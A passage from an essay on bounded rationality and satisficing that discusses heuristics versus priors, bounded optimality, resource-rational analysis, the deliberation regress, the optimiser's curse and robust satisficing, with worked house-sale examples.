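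Models with priors of intermediate strength lie between regression and each heuristic. Parpart and colleagues tested these on the same 20 data sets. For the first model, they used training sets of 10, 20 and 115 pairs (two of the data sets were too small for 115) and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set and at every training size. The second model also did best with intermediate priors in all 20 data sets.

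The first test also showed that some of tallying's advantage in other tests had come from regression getting the direction of a cue wrong. When the learner knew in advance which way the cues pointed, regression without a strong prior did better than tallying.

The owner who predicts bids can do better by combining the mean of past bids with her guess of $16,000. With four past bids, the mean has an expected squared error of 1 and the guess has an error of 0.25. Giving the mean a weight of 0.2 and the guess a weight of 0.8 lowers the error to 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20. With 16 bids, each method alone has an error of 0.25, and equal weights halve it to 0.125. A compromise also helps in the three-day sale. Suppose an owner has seen one real bid but acts as though she had also seen each of the three possible offers once. If she calculates her policy from these four bids before the sale starts,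 it is as good as the ideal policy whichever bid she really saw, and she averages $18,222.

### When less information is more

Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote that, where less is more, "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if those strategies took no extra time or effort. The results of Parpart and colleagues are strong evidence against this. In each of the 20 data sets that researchers had used to argue for simple rules, at least one model that used all the information did better than the simple rule.

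But someone has to choose the strength of the prior. Parpart and colleagues tried a range of strengths and compared their results on the test pairs, which a person making a real prediction cannot do. The owner with four past bids needs to know roughly how far off her guess is before she can choose the weight of 0.2. If she chooses 0.5 instead, her error is about 0.31, which is worse than if she had ignored the bids. The owner in the three-day sale reached the ideal because her prior matched the true odds exactly. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian guarantee holds for a correctly specified model.

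A weaker version of the claim therefore still holds. Someone with little data and no good reason to choose a particular prior may predict best with the method that uses the least information. The method helps her because of its strong built-in assumptions, not its simplicity. In some environments, those assumptions reduce variance more than they increase bias.

Parpart and colleagues think that heuristics do well because their priors come close to the real structure of the environment, while Gigerenzer and Brighton emphasise that take-the-best works even though the cues are not independent. The two views are compatible, because an assumption can be false and still be close enough, as the guess of $16,000 was.

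Neither group's tests cover the kind of uncertainty on which Artinger and colleagues base their case for satisficing. The 20 data sets list all the options, cues and possible answers, leaving only the probabilities unknown, so they are examples of ambiguity. When such lists are incomplete, it is hard to say what a correctly specified prior would be, so the Bayesian guarantee is of little use. But nobody has shown that a simple rule does better in general under those conditions. Investment comes closer to this kind of uncertainty, since markets change in ways that past prices don't reveal. The evidence there is that equal division is hard to beat reliably, though far from unbeatable.

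Parpart and colleagues leave open whether a brain could run the intermediate models. If it can, people who seem to use take-the-best may be doing something more sophisticated that usually gives the same answers. If the calculations are intractable, people may use simple rules as approximations that take less effort. Effort would then be part of the explanation, which would bring back the accuracy-effort trade-off that Gigerenzer and Brighton set out to replace.

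## The view that satisficing is optimising with the costs counted

Satisficing may be a form of optimising once the effort of deciding is counted. Someone who stops at a good-enough option may be following the best possible policy, given the effort it would take to find more options and think for longer. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) compare their version of this idea with economist George Stigler's 1961 version, in which shoppers balance the time it takes to compare prices against the money they save.

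### The price of another offer

Suppose a house owner can see as many buyers as she likes, one at a time, but finding each one costs her c. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for $10,000 and 1 for $20,000. She is in the same position after every refusal, so her best threshold r never changes, unlike in the three-day sale.

At the threshold, she should be indifferent between taking the offer and paying for another. The next offer is better than r with probability 1 − r, and when it is better, the average improvement is (1 − r)/2. If it is worse, she refuses it and is back where she was, with a search that is worth r to her. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − r)²/2, and at the threshold this must equal the cost:

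(1 − r)² ÷ 2 = c, which gives r = 1 − √(2c).

If each offer costs 0.02, or $200, then r is 0.8, or $18,000. One offer in five is at least that high, so she expects to see five offers at a total cost of 0.1. The offers she accepts average 0.9, which leaves her with 0.8, or $18,000, on average after costs.

An observer could not distinguish this owner from a satisficer, because she takes the first offer that meets her aspiration level. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adaptive aspiration level is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

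Her level doesn't have to be exactly right. If she set it at $17,000, she would average $17,833 after costs, and at $19,000 she would average $17,500. Taking the first offer of any size would leave her with $14,800. Most of the gain therefore comes from setting a level that is roughly right, and an owner who guessed such a level would do nearly as well as one who calculated the best one.

This defence of satisficing works only if there is a cost. As c approaches zero, r approaches 1, and the owner should hold out for nearly the highest possible price. The philosopher Michael Slote defends a stronger kind of satisficing. His example is a seller who asks a satisfactory price although she could get more without extra delay or risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, replies that her choice seems reasonable only because such a case is hard to imagine. If the extra money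 really has no cost, she could at least give it to charity. Someone who defends satisficing by counting costs has to agree with Thorstad.

### A market that falls short

The formula also depends on the assumption about offers. Suppose no buyer will ever pay more than 0.75, or $17,500, and offers are equally likely to fall anywhere below that. An owner who still uses the threshold of $18,000 will never sell, and after 50 offers she will have spent $10,000.

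A second owner also starts at $18,000, but lowers her level by $1,000 after every five refusals. She is certain to sell eventually, and she averages about $14,300 after costs. If she had known the true maximum, the same calculation would have given her a threshold, and an average, of about $15,800. She still does far better than the owner who never stops, whose losses are unlimited. If offers really do go up to $20,000, as she expects, lowering her level costs her only about $75 on average compared with the best fixed threshold.

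A defender of optimisation can reply that the first owner was wrong to be certain. Suppose she had given a 10 per cent chance to a maximum of $17,500 and a 90 per cent chance to $20,000. Each offer below $17,500 is 4/3 times as likely under the lower maximum, so after eight such offers in a row she would think the lower maximum slightly more likely. After 16 she would be about 92 per cent sure of it. Her best threshold would fall during the search, as an aspiration level does in Simon's account.

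This reply shows that adjusting a level can be part of an optimal policy. But the reply works only if the owner gave the actual market some probability before she began, and it makes her calculation harder, because she has to work out how each refusal will change her beliefs. The second owner lowered her level without any idea why buyers were offering so little. Her rule still has built-in assumptions, but she didn't have to list the possible markets.

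### The best program for a machine

The formula for r includes the cost of getting an offer but not the time and effort of thinking. This omission hardly matters for the owner, who only has to find a square root, but it matters for a chess player, whose effort goes almost entirely into thinking. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compare several ways to define rationality for an agent whose calculations take time.

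A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action given what it knows, which no real chess player can do. A weaker requirement is that the agent eventually finds the move that was best when it started thinking. Existing methods can do that in principle, but a program that uses them may take 10⁵⁰ times longer than the game allows.

A decision-maker could also choose the best series of calculations for each decision, counting the time they take. The British statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the calculations also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

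Their own proposal is bounded optimality, which applies to the agent's whole program instead of its separate actions or calculations. For a machine M, let L be the set of programs M can run. Let V(l, M, E) be the average value of the outcomes when M runs program l in the environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l in L for which V(l, M, E) is highest.

Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one of these must have the best average result under tournament rules, even though it will make mistakes.

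Russell and Subramanian prove which program is best for some simple machines. In one example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the machine must act after exactly 6 seconds, the best program is the second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, the third procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing, so it is worth 0.21 on average. The second is worth 0.25, and no combination of the three does better. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the single procedure whose answer is worth most after that reduction.

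They also simulated a machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. The machine reads more accurately when it calculates for longer, but the time between letters varies. Running several neural networks in order, from quick to slow, did about 7 per cent better than the best single network at the most profitable speed, with no extra computing power.

Satisficing has a limited place in this theory. Russell and Subramanian note that Simon's followers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but only for an agent whose design was otherwise fixed. Bounded optimality leaves open whether the agent should use an aspiration level at all. One of their general-purpose programs does use one, running longer and longer procedures until the quality of a result reaches a set level. If the level is right and the machine is several times faster,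 this program does at least as well as the best program for any known deadline or penalty for delay. But the right level depends on how quickly an answer loses value with time, so someone has to work out the level for each problem.

### Putting a price on thought

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. Identifying the best possible mind would mean comparing whole lives, so they divide a life into separate decisions and charge each one for the time and mental resources it takes away from the others. The best heuristic h for a person is then the one that maximises

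E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)].

Here E is the expected value, and u(result) is the utility of the decision or judgement that h leads to. The cost depends on how long h takes (t), the mental resources it occupies (ρ), and what those resources would have been worth elsewhere (λ). Only heuristics that the person's brain can carry out are considered, so a method that requires her to apply Bayes' theorem in her head may not be available.

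They use this formula to explain anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay too close to an initial guess. Psychologists have usually treated anchoring as an error. Suppose someone's first guess is 40 too high, each adjustment halves the remaining error, and she loses one point for every unit of error in her final answer (the figures are invented). Each adjustment also takes time, which adds to her loss. The last two columns give her total loss.

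| Adjustments | Remaining error | Loss if each adjustment costs 4 | Loss if each adjustment costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 29 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 18.5 | 34.5 |

When each adjustment loses her 4 points, she should stop after three and accept an answer that is still 5 too high. When each loses her 8, she should stop after two, with an answer that is 10 too high. If errors lose her twice as many points and each adjustment loses her 4, she should make four adjustments. The best policy can therefore produce an estimate that stays too close to the first guess.

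*Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) presents a similar model, except that the adjustments are random. The mind proposes a change to its current estimate and accepts it with a certain probability. After enough steps, the estimates would follow the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives, but the best number of steps may be so small that the estimates still lean towards the starting value. In two later experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted less when time cost them more, and more when errors cost them more. This was true whether people had come up with the starting value themselves or the experimenters had provided it.

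The experiments show that people respond to costs in the right direction, but not that they make the best possible trade-off. Someone who simply hurried whenever the time cost was high would also adjust less.

A model would provide even less support if researchers inferred its costs from people's behaviour. In the house sale, any threshold r is optimal if each offer costs (1 − r)²/2. An owner who accepts $15,000 behaves optimally if each offer costs her $1,250, and one who insists on $19,000 does so if it costs her $50. If nobody can measure the cost separately, the claim that satisficers optimise fits whatever they do. The anchoring experiments avoid this problem because the researchers varied the costs themselves. Lieder and Griffiths recommend revising a model's assumptions about the mind when its predictions fail. This is normal scientific practice, but it makes independent measurements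 important.

Their approach can also produce new predictions about satisficing. Lieder and colleagues programmed a computer to search for the best strategy in a game where people choose between bets whose payoffs are hidden until they click on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the search found a strategy that nobody had described before. A person using it checks only what each bet pays in the most likely outcome, and takes the first bet whose payoff there is high enough. This combines an aspiration level with deciding on one cue, as in take-the-best. In a follow-up experiment, people used the strategy in the kind of problem for which it is optimal.

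The match is looser in experiments on planning. People achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but their steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how close people come to the ideal, and present their approach as a method for building models, not as a new standard for judging people.

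### Deciding how much to decide

Including the cost of thought in a decision creates a further problem, because estimating that cost takes thought too. Suppose that the person in Savage's example, who bets on a remote digit of π, wins $10 if she names it correctly. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1, and computing the digit makes sense if it costs less than $9. If she doesn't know how long the computation will take, she can try to estimate that first, but she would have to decide whether the estimate was worth the trouble.

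The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Good, who suggested in 1983 that the bettor imagine an accomplice who knows the digit but withholds some of the information. Although she can't coherently doubt a mathematical truth, she can be uncertain about what the accomplice knows. She can therefore give each possible digit a probability of one in ten, but this doesn't settle how long she should think before she bets.

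In his 1996 survey *Why Bounded Rationality?*, the American economist John Conlisk described the difficulty in general terms. Adding the cost of solving a problem to the problem itself produces a harder problem. Solving the harder problem has its own uncounted cost, and adding that cost produces a third problem, and so on.

Thorstad describes the same regress as a series of levels. At level 0, the house owner chooses whether to accept an offer. At level 1, she chooses a method for making that decision, such as calculating a threshold, guessing one, or paying an adviser. At level 2, she chooses how to select a method. Every level seems to improve on the one before it for the same reason, so it is unclear where she should stop. The problems also become less and less like any that a person with limited time could face.

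Some economists have tried to solve the whole series at once. Thorstad reports that Barton Lipman proved in 1991 that, after enough levels, the problems settle into one that includes every option for acting and deliberating. A rational agent would take the best option in this final problem. The levels needed to reach it are usually too many to count, even in an endless list. In 2000, Philippe Mongin looked for conditions under which deliberating at higher levels eventually leads to the same action. According to Thorstad, Mongin found a solution only for agents whose deliberation leads to the same action in every state of the world. An owner like that would make the same choice whatever buyers offered her. Lipman's result may show that the series has a consistent end, but it doesn't reduce the owner's work.

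For some problems, the regress does little harm. In the market where offers go up to $20,000, an owner who guesses a threshold of $17,000 loses only $167 compared with using the best threshold. Thinking about her threshold, or about whether to think about it, could gain her no more than that. But she can be sure of this only if she already knows roughly what the market is like. In the market where offers stop at $17,500, briefly doubting her threshold of $18,000 could have saved her from an unlimited loss.

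The philosopher Jon Elster thought that satisficing ends the regress, because at some level the agent can stop deliberating and act. Thorstad agrees that people have to act without deliberating at some level, but he doesn't think satisficing explains why this is rational. A satisficer has to choose an aspiration level, an order in which to look at options, and a way to change the level. She can deliberate about each of these, so she again faces the question of how much to deliberate.

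Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if no other available action has higher expected utility, and a method of deliberating is rational if no other available method does, counting the time and effort of using it. The two judgements can differ. In one of his examples, someone needs a hotel room for a conference and takes the first one under $150, within five miles, and up to standard in a few other ways. She rejects an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Thorstad thinks her booking may be irrational even though satisficing was a rational way to choose.

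Simon put it differently in 1976, writing that behaviour is "procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On that view, the booking is rational because the method behind it is. *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (Thorstad 2023) makes the corresponding claim about beliefs, that a belief may be irrational even though the believer could have avoided it only by using a wasteful method of inquiry. Thorstad thinks it is misleading to mention the irrational belief and leave out the rational method.

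The separation of levels stops one version of the regress. If an owner's choice of method were rational only when she had made it by another rational method, which she had also chosen rationally, and so on, nobody could meet the standard. Thorstad drops that condition and counts her method as rational if it is the best one open to her, even if she picked it up from her parents and has never thought about it. He adds that people probably face only the first few levels, because they cannot deliberate at higher ones.

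But his solution doesn't help the owner decide when to stop thinking. It also makes the claim that satisficing is optimal harder to verify. Because Thorstad requires the best option at every level, the owner's satisficing is rational only if no other method available to her would have left her better off. Checking this means comparing the methods, which may be harder than choosing between offers.

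### Finding the best procedure

Both bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis avoid the regress by having someone or something other than the decision-maker choose the procedure. In Russell and Subramanian's account, the machine's designer chooses it, and the designer's thinking time does not count against the machine. Lieder and Griffiths emphasise that people never have to solve the formula themselves. They believe that evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good procedures for most decisions. This also answers an objection by Gigerenzer and two colleagues, who wrote that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". This difficulty doesn't matter if the person facing the decision doesn't have to carry out the optimisation.

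The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have argued that moving the problem in this way doesn't make it easier. When a theory implies that the mind computes something intractable, psychologists often reply that people use heuristics. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) argues that this reply fails. A heuristic that always gave the right answer quickly would show that the task was tractable, and one that often gives a different answer is not computing what the theory claims. The paper recommends changing the theory of the task instead. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and Wright later examined five interpretations of the weaker claim that people only behave "as if" they optimised, which Friedman made for economics, and concluded that none of them avoids the problem.

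Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, apply the argument to the search for good procedures. In their general problem of adaptation, we are given a set of situations, the way an agent perceives them, the actions it can take, and a score between 0 and 1 for how good each action is in each situation. We are also given the possible kinds of mind, each with a cost. The task is to find a kind of mind whose average score is at least v and whose cost is at most d.

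Rich and colleagues prove that finding a well-adapted mind is intractable for the kind of minds that Lieder and Griffiths describe. The proof uses a puzzle known to be hard: given a collection of items and a list of groups of three, pick groups so that every item appears exactly once. Rich and colleagues show how to translate any such puzzle quickly into a problem of adaptation. A fast general method for finding a well-adapted mind would therefore let us solve all these puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that.

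The result also affects the theory of ecological rationality. Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each suited to certain situations. Each heuristic is easy to use, but something has to assemble the set and match it to the world. Because each one ignores most of the available information, it may fail to distinguish situations that require different actions, and a change that helps in one can do harm in another. Rich and colleagues prove that finding a suitable toolbox is intractable as well. Requiring only a good enough toolbox doesn't make the problem tractable in general, because v can be far below 1.

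By contrast, they find that a mind that maximises expected utility is easy to specify. A short program can try every action in every possible situation and pick the best, but running it takes far too long. The classical agent therefore has to do the hard work with every decision, while a toolbox requires that work before the agent makes any decisions.

Rich and colleagues treat evolution as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection, and argue that random searches can't reliably solve intractable problems either. Many people first object that evolution isn't a computer and has had billions of years. Extra time doesn't help much if the work grows exponentially. When each additional feature of the environment doubles the number of possibilities, a search that lasts a thousand times longer can handle only about ten more features. Rich and colleagues add that combining biological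 evolution with culture or deliberate teaching would not remove the limit.

A better reply is that evolution doesn't have to solve the problem as they define it. Natural selection has no fixed standard v to meet, and favours whichever organisms do better than their rivals. A species whose procedures fall short may die out, and most have. This explains how fairly good heuristics could spread without anything having solved the general problem. But on this account the heuristics need not be the best possible, or even reach any particular standard. Lieder and Griffiths accept part of this, writing that we shouldn't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, because the processes that adapt them are limited too.

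The proofs also show only that no fast method works for every possible environment, not that the environments people live in are among the difficult ones. Russell and Subramanian's postcode reader is a much easier case. With 40 networks to choose from, there are about a trillion sequences in which each network is more accurate than the one before, too many to test one by one. But their algorithm uses the structure of the problem to find the best sequence in roughly a million steps. A large number of possible procedures therefore does not prove that finding the best one is hard.

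They also have a result about machines that learn their procedures from experience. If each procedure is within 0.03 of the best one with the same running time, and the machine's estimates of their quality are off by at most 0.01, the program it builds from them is at most 0.05 worse than the best program. This requires the environment to stay the same while the machine learns, and each decision to be independent of the last. They admit that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for a wider range of programs, and they propose a weaker standard for those cases. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as any other program does on the original machine.

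Rich and colleagues agree that the world must be "friendly" in some way, since people do manage to act sensibly. But they point out that to explain this success, someone has to identify the features that make real environments easier and prove that finding good procedures is tractable when those features are present. Russell and Subramanian did this for a mail sorter, but nobody has done it for the range of decisions a person makes in a lifetime. Rich and colleagues think it likely that evolution has solved only part of the problem of finding good procedures, and has left people able to put together their own strategies as they need them. If so, people have to solve some of that problem themselves, with the same limited time and computing power they need for the decision itself.

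## Whether built-in assumptions by themselves lead to satisficing

Limits on time and computing power would give people a reason to satisfice even if everything they assumed about the world were true. To find out what built-in assumptions add, we can sort problems by whether the assumptions are sound and whether anyone can compute the option they rank highest with a reasonable amount of time and computing power. The assumptions are sound if that option is the best available, or close to it.

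| | Top-ranked option computable | Top-ranked option not computable |
|---|---|---|
| Sound assumptions | A reliable road map: no reason to accept less than the best | Chess: the amount of calculation is a reason to satisfice |
| Unsound assumptions | A portfolio worked out from misleading past prices: an exact answer to the wrong problem | Planning a career: both difficulties at once |

### A problem with no reason to satisfice

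Suppose a driver wants to get from A to E as quickly as possible, and her map shows these roads (the figures are invented):

| Road | A–B | A–C | B–C | B–D | C–D | C–E | D–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a method in 1959 that finds the quickest route by working outwards from the start. The nearest junction is C, at 2 minutes. Going through C, the driver can reach B in 3 minutes instead of 4, D in 10 and E in 12. B is the next nearest, and going through it cuts the time to D to 8 minutes. Going on from D cuts the time to E to 10, so the quickest route is A–C–B–D–E. No road takes less than zero minutes, so a detour through a more distant junction can never improve on a time the method has already settled.

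A driver who accepts any route under 13 minutes might drive two extra minutes on A–C–E to avoid a calculation that a phone can do in a fraction of a second. The calculation is manageable on large maps too. In a town of 20 by 20 square blocks, about 138 billion equally short routes join opposite corners, but the method only has to process 441 junctions.

This problem has all the assumptions that step 1 describes. The map determines which roads count as options and describes each road only by its driving time, which assumes usual traffic. The driver still has no reason to satisfice, so step 1 alone cannot lead to step 4. Satisficing also does not require unsound assumptions. The house owner who paid $200 to find each buyer knew exactly how offers were distributed, and her best policy was still to take the first offer of at least $18,000.

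Now suppose the road between B and C is closed. A driver who knows this removes it from her map and finds A–B–D–E, which takes 11 minutes. One who doesn't know drives to C, discovers the closure, and needs 12 minutes in all. A satisficer with the same map does no better if the first acceptable route she notices uses that road. False assumptions are therefore a reason to satisfice only if they do less harm to a satisficer than to an optimiser. They might, because someone who always takes the quickest route on the map will tend to pick roads that look quicker than they are.

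### The optimiser's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Suppose a buyer compares ten houses, each worth exactly $300,000 to her. Her estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $10,000. By Smith and Winkler's calculation, the highest of the ten estimates is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average. If she picks the house with the highest estimate, she will therefore expect it to be worth about $315,400 on average, when it is worth $300,000. With three houses, the average error is 0.85 standard deviations.

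*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option will, on average, turn out no better than estimated. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

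A buyer can be disappointed without having chosen badly. The ten houses are equally good, so the buyer could not have done better. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the average disappointment as 0.54 standard deviations, replacing an original figure of 0.22 that came from a faulty simulation. But someone who takes the highest estimate still picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for someone who chooses at random.

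A false assumption that affects every option equally doesn't harm the choice either. If the buyer overrates the neighbourhood and so values every house $20,000 too high, her ranking of the houses stays the same.

The real loss comes when some estimates are less reliable than others. The blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* that an option may look better than its rival only because its estimate is more uncertain. Suppose houses of a certain kind are worth $300,000 to the buyer on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000. After a quick visit, she values one at $340,000, with a standard error of $40,000. With a surveyor's help, she values another at $320,000, with a standard error of $10,000.

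Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what she knew beforehand, using Bayes' theorem. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the result is

corrected value = m + (estimate − m) × σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

where m is the average value of such houses, σ is the standard deviation of their true values, and s is the standard error of the estimate. The house she saw briefly keeps only a fifth of its lead over the average, which makes it worth $308,000. The surveyed house keeps four fifths and is worth $316,000. Choosing by the raw estimates would lose her $8,000 on average. If s were the same for both houses, the correction would shrink both leads in the same proportion and leave the order unchanged.

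Someone who chooses by corrected values is not disappointed on average if the probabilities behind the correction are right. Ben-Haim objects by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions. The buyer's ranking does depend on them. For example, the house she saw briefly comes first again if σ is more than about $37,000.

One answer is to estimate σ from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can do this. Suppose the buyer's estimates for many surveyed houses have a standard deviation of $22,400. Variances add, so if the errors have a standard deviation of $10,000, the true values have one of about $20,000. This still assumes that the houses are comparable, just as a program that learns from earlier tasks must assume that the tasks are related.

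Satisficers also tend to overestimate the value of what they choose. The economist Robert Marks (2013) calls this the "Satisficer's Curse", which arises whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. If the buyer had gone through equally good houses one at a time and taken the first with an estimate above $310,000, that estimate would have been about $15,300 too high on average, almost the same error as when she took the highest of ten.

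The house owner who receives cash offers is in a better position than this buyer. An offer of $16,000 is worth $16,000 even if her beliefs about the market are all false. Only the value of waiting depends on those beliefs, and a satisficer never calculates it. So an owner who lowered her level after refusals could sell in a market where the supposedly optimal threshold would have kept her searching forever. Doubtful assumptions therefore give the strongest reason to satisfice when a person can see what an option is worth but must guess what else she might find.

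### Three responses to a doubtful model

Often the options themselves have uncertain results. Suppose an owner can sell her house at auction (A) or sign a contract with a builder (B). Her profit, in thousands of dollars, depends on the market:

| | Strong market | Weak market |
|---|---|---|
| A: auction | 10 | 2 |
| B: contract | 5 | 4 |

She has a model that gives a probability p for a strong market, but she doesn't trust it.

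If utility equals profit, expected utility is 2 + 8p for A and 4 + p for B, so A is better if p exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If the model puts p at 60 per cent and she thinks it is off by no more than 30 points, she should still choose A. Doubt about a model therefore matters only if it is large enough to change the choice.

Savage proposed another criterion, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same state. A has a regret of 0 in a strong market and 2 in a weak one, while B has regrets of 5 and 0. A's largest regret is smaller, so the criterion selects A without using probabilities.

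The owner could also require a profit of at least 4 in every state, perhaps because she has a debt to pay. Only B meets that requirement. If she required only 2, both options would pass, and a satisficer would take whichever she considered first.

Minimax regret has a weakness that bears directly on built-in assumptions, because it can make the choice between two options depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose the owner hears of a third option that pays 0 in a strong market and 9 in a weak one. A's largest regret rises to 7, B's stays at 5, and the new option's is 10. She should now choose B instead of A, even though she rejects the new option.

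Doubt about probabilities can even support choosing the highest estimate. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) reports Chen and Guggenberger's result for trials that test several treatments on equal numbers of patients, each of whom either recovers or doesn't. Choosing the treatment with the most recoveries, and breaking ties at random, minimizes the largest possible regret.

### Robust satisficing

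Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend choosing by a minimum requirement, like the owner's 4, as a general method. They think that when nobody can meaningfully assign probabilities, a rational person should decide what outcome is good enough, then take the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. They call this robust satisficing. With the owner's requirement of 4, it selects B, which succeeds in both markets. Raising the requirement to 6 changes the choice to A, because B can't reach 6 in either market.

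Ben-Haim's lecture notes measure how wrong an estimate can be before the option fails:

robustness = (estimate − requirement) ÷ s

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both of the buyer's houses cost $310,000, and she wants one worth at least that much to her. The house she saw briefly has a robustness of 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, and the surveyed house has one of 10 ÷ 10 = 1. She chooses the surveyed house, as the Bayesian correction recommended, without having to know what such houses are usually worth.

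Ben-Haim also proves that, under certain conditions, the most robust option is the one most likely to succeed, which he remarks "sounds like a free lunch". This holds, for example, if true values are normally distributed around the estimates, with standard deviations proportional to s. If the standard deviations equal s, the two houses have a 77 and an 84 per cent chance of being worth at least $310,000. If the standard deviations are twice as large, the chances fall to 65 and 69 per cent, but the order stays the same.

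But the theorem assumes that true values are centred on the raw estimates, and the optimiser's curse is a reason to doubt that. If the buyer requires $318,000, the house she saw briefly has the higher robustness, 0.55 against 0.2. But if such houses average $300,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, its chance of being worth that much is 29 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the surveyed house. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of Ben-Haim's approach, objects more generally that the approach measures robustness outwards from an estimate, so it offers little protection when the estimate may be far from the truth.

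A defender of expected utility can reply, as with Simon's two values, that the requirement is a utility function that assigns 1 to profits of at least 4 and 0 to all others. Maximising expected utility then maximises the owner's chance of success, and robustness is a proxy for that chance when Ben-Haim's conditions hold. Zeelenberg (2015), commenting on a later paper by Schwartz, instead connects robust satisficing with minimising regret. The owner's choice shows that these aims can conflict, since minimax regret selects A and a requirement of 4 selects B.

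Someone who uses robust satisficing compares all the options and takes the most robust one, so the method is not satisficing in Simon's sense. Doubt about a model may justify setting a requirement for outcomes without justifying stopping the search early.

### Choosing without a single model

The economist Charles Manski starts from doubtful assumptions too, but he recommends rules that optimise. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he objects to using simplicity to choose one theory from several that fit the data. Milton Friedman admitted in 1953 that such a choice is partly arbitrary, but Manski points out that Friedman never explained why anyone has to make it. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dominitz and Manski raise the same objection to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, saying they know of no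 serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely than complex ones.

Their example of an American election poll shows what someone can conclude without selecting one theory. In May 2024, 54.4 per cent of the people who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of those contacted had answered. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't answer resemble those who do, apart from differences they can correct for, and report a single number. Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. If we assume that the two groups differ by at most 5 points (an invented limit), the range is about 49.5 to 59.3 per cent. Polling more people in the same way would not narrow this range. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the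 "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

He then applies a criterion such as minimax regret to all the possibilities that remain. The best choice by this criterion is often a mixture of options. If the owner had seven similar houses, she could auction five and sell two to the builder, and her total regret would be 10 in either market. Her regret could reach 14 if she auctioned all seven, and 35 if she sold them all to the builder. Manski and two colleagues have applied the criterion to climate policy, where several dozen groups run different models and nobody can identify the best one.

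Manski accepts that such a choice is only "reasonable" and cannot be called optimal, because another criterion might select a different option. This supports the claim in step 2 that no neutral ideal exists. But an owner who follows expected utility, minimax regret or the rule of choosing the best worst case still compares every listed option and takes the one that scores best, rather than stopping at the first acceptable one.

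These criteria still need a complete list of states. Dominitz and Manski (2026) try to relax this requirement in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They give each state a number from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs on the list, and add a catch-all state for everything unlisted. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to 1. Someone using minimax regret multiplies the regret in each state by that state's number. The same adjustment often fails for the best-worst-case rule, because multiplying a pay-off by a small number can make a barely possible state look like the worst.

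Dominitz and Manski propose setting limits on the possible results in the catch-all state. Suppose the owner thinks that in an unforeseen situation, the auction might bring anything from a loss of 8 to a profit of 10, and the contract a profit of 3 to 6. The auction's regret could then be as high as 14 and the contract's as high as 7. If both markets have full membership, she should choose the auction when the catch-all state's number is below about 0.36, and the contract when it is higher. But the number and the limits are new built-in assumptions that she has to supply. If she has no idea how bad an unforeseen result could be, she can't get an answer from the method.

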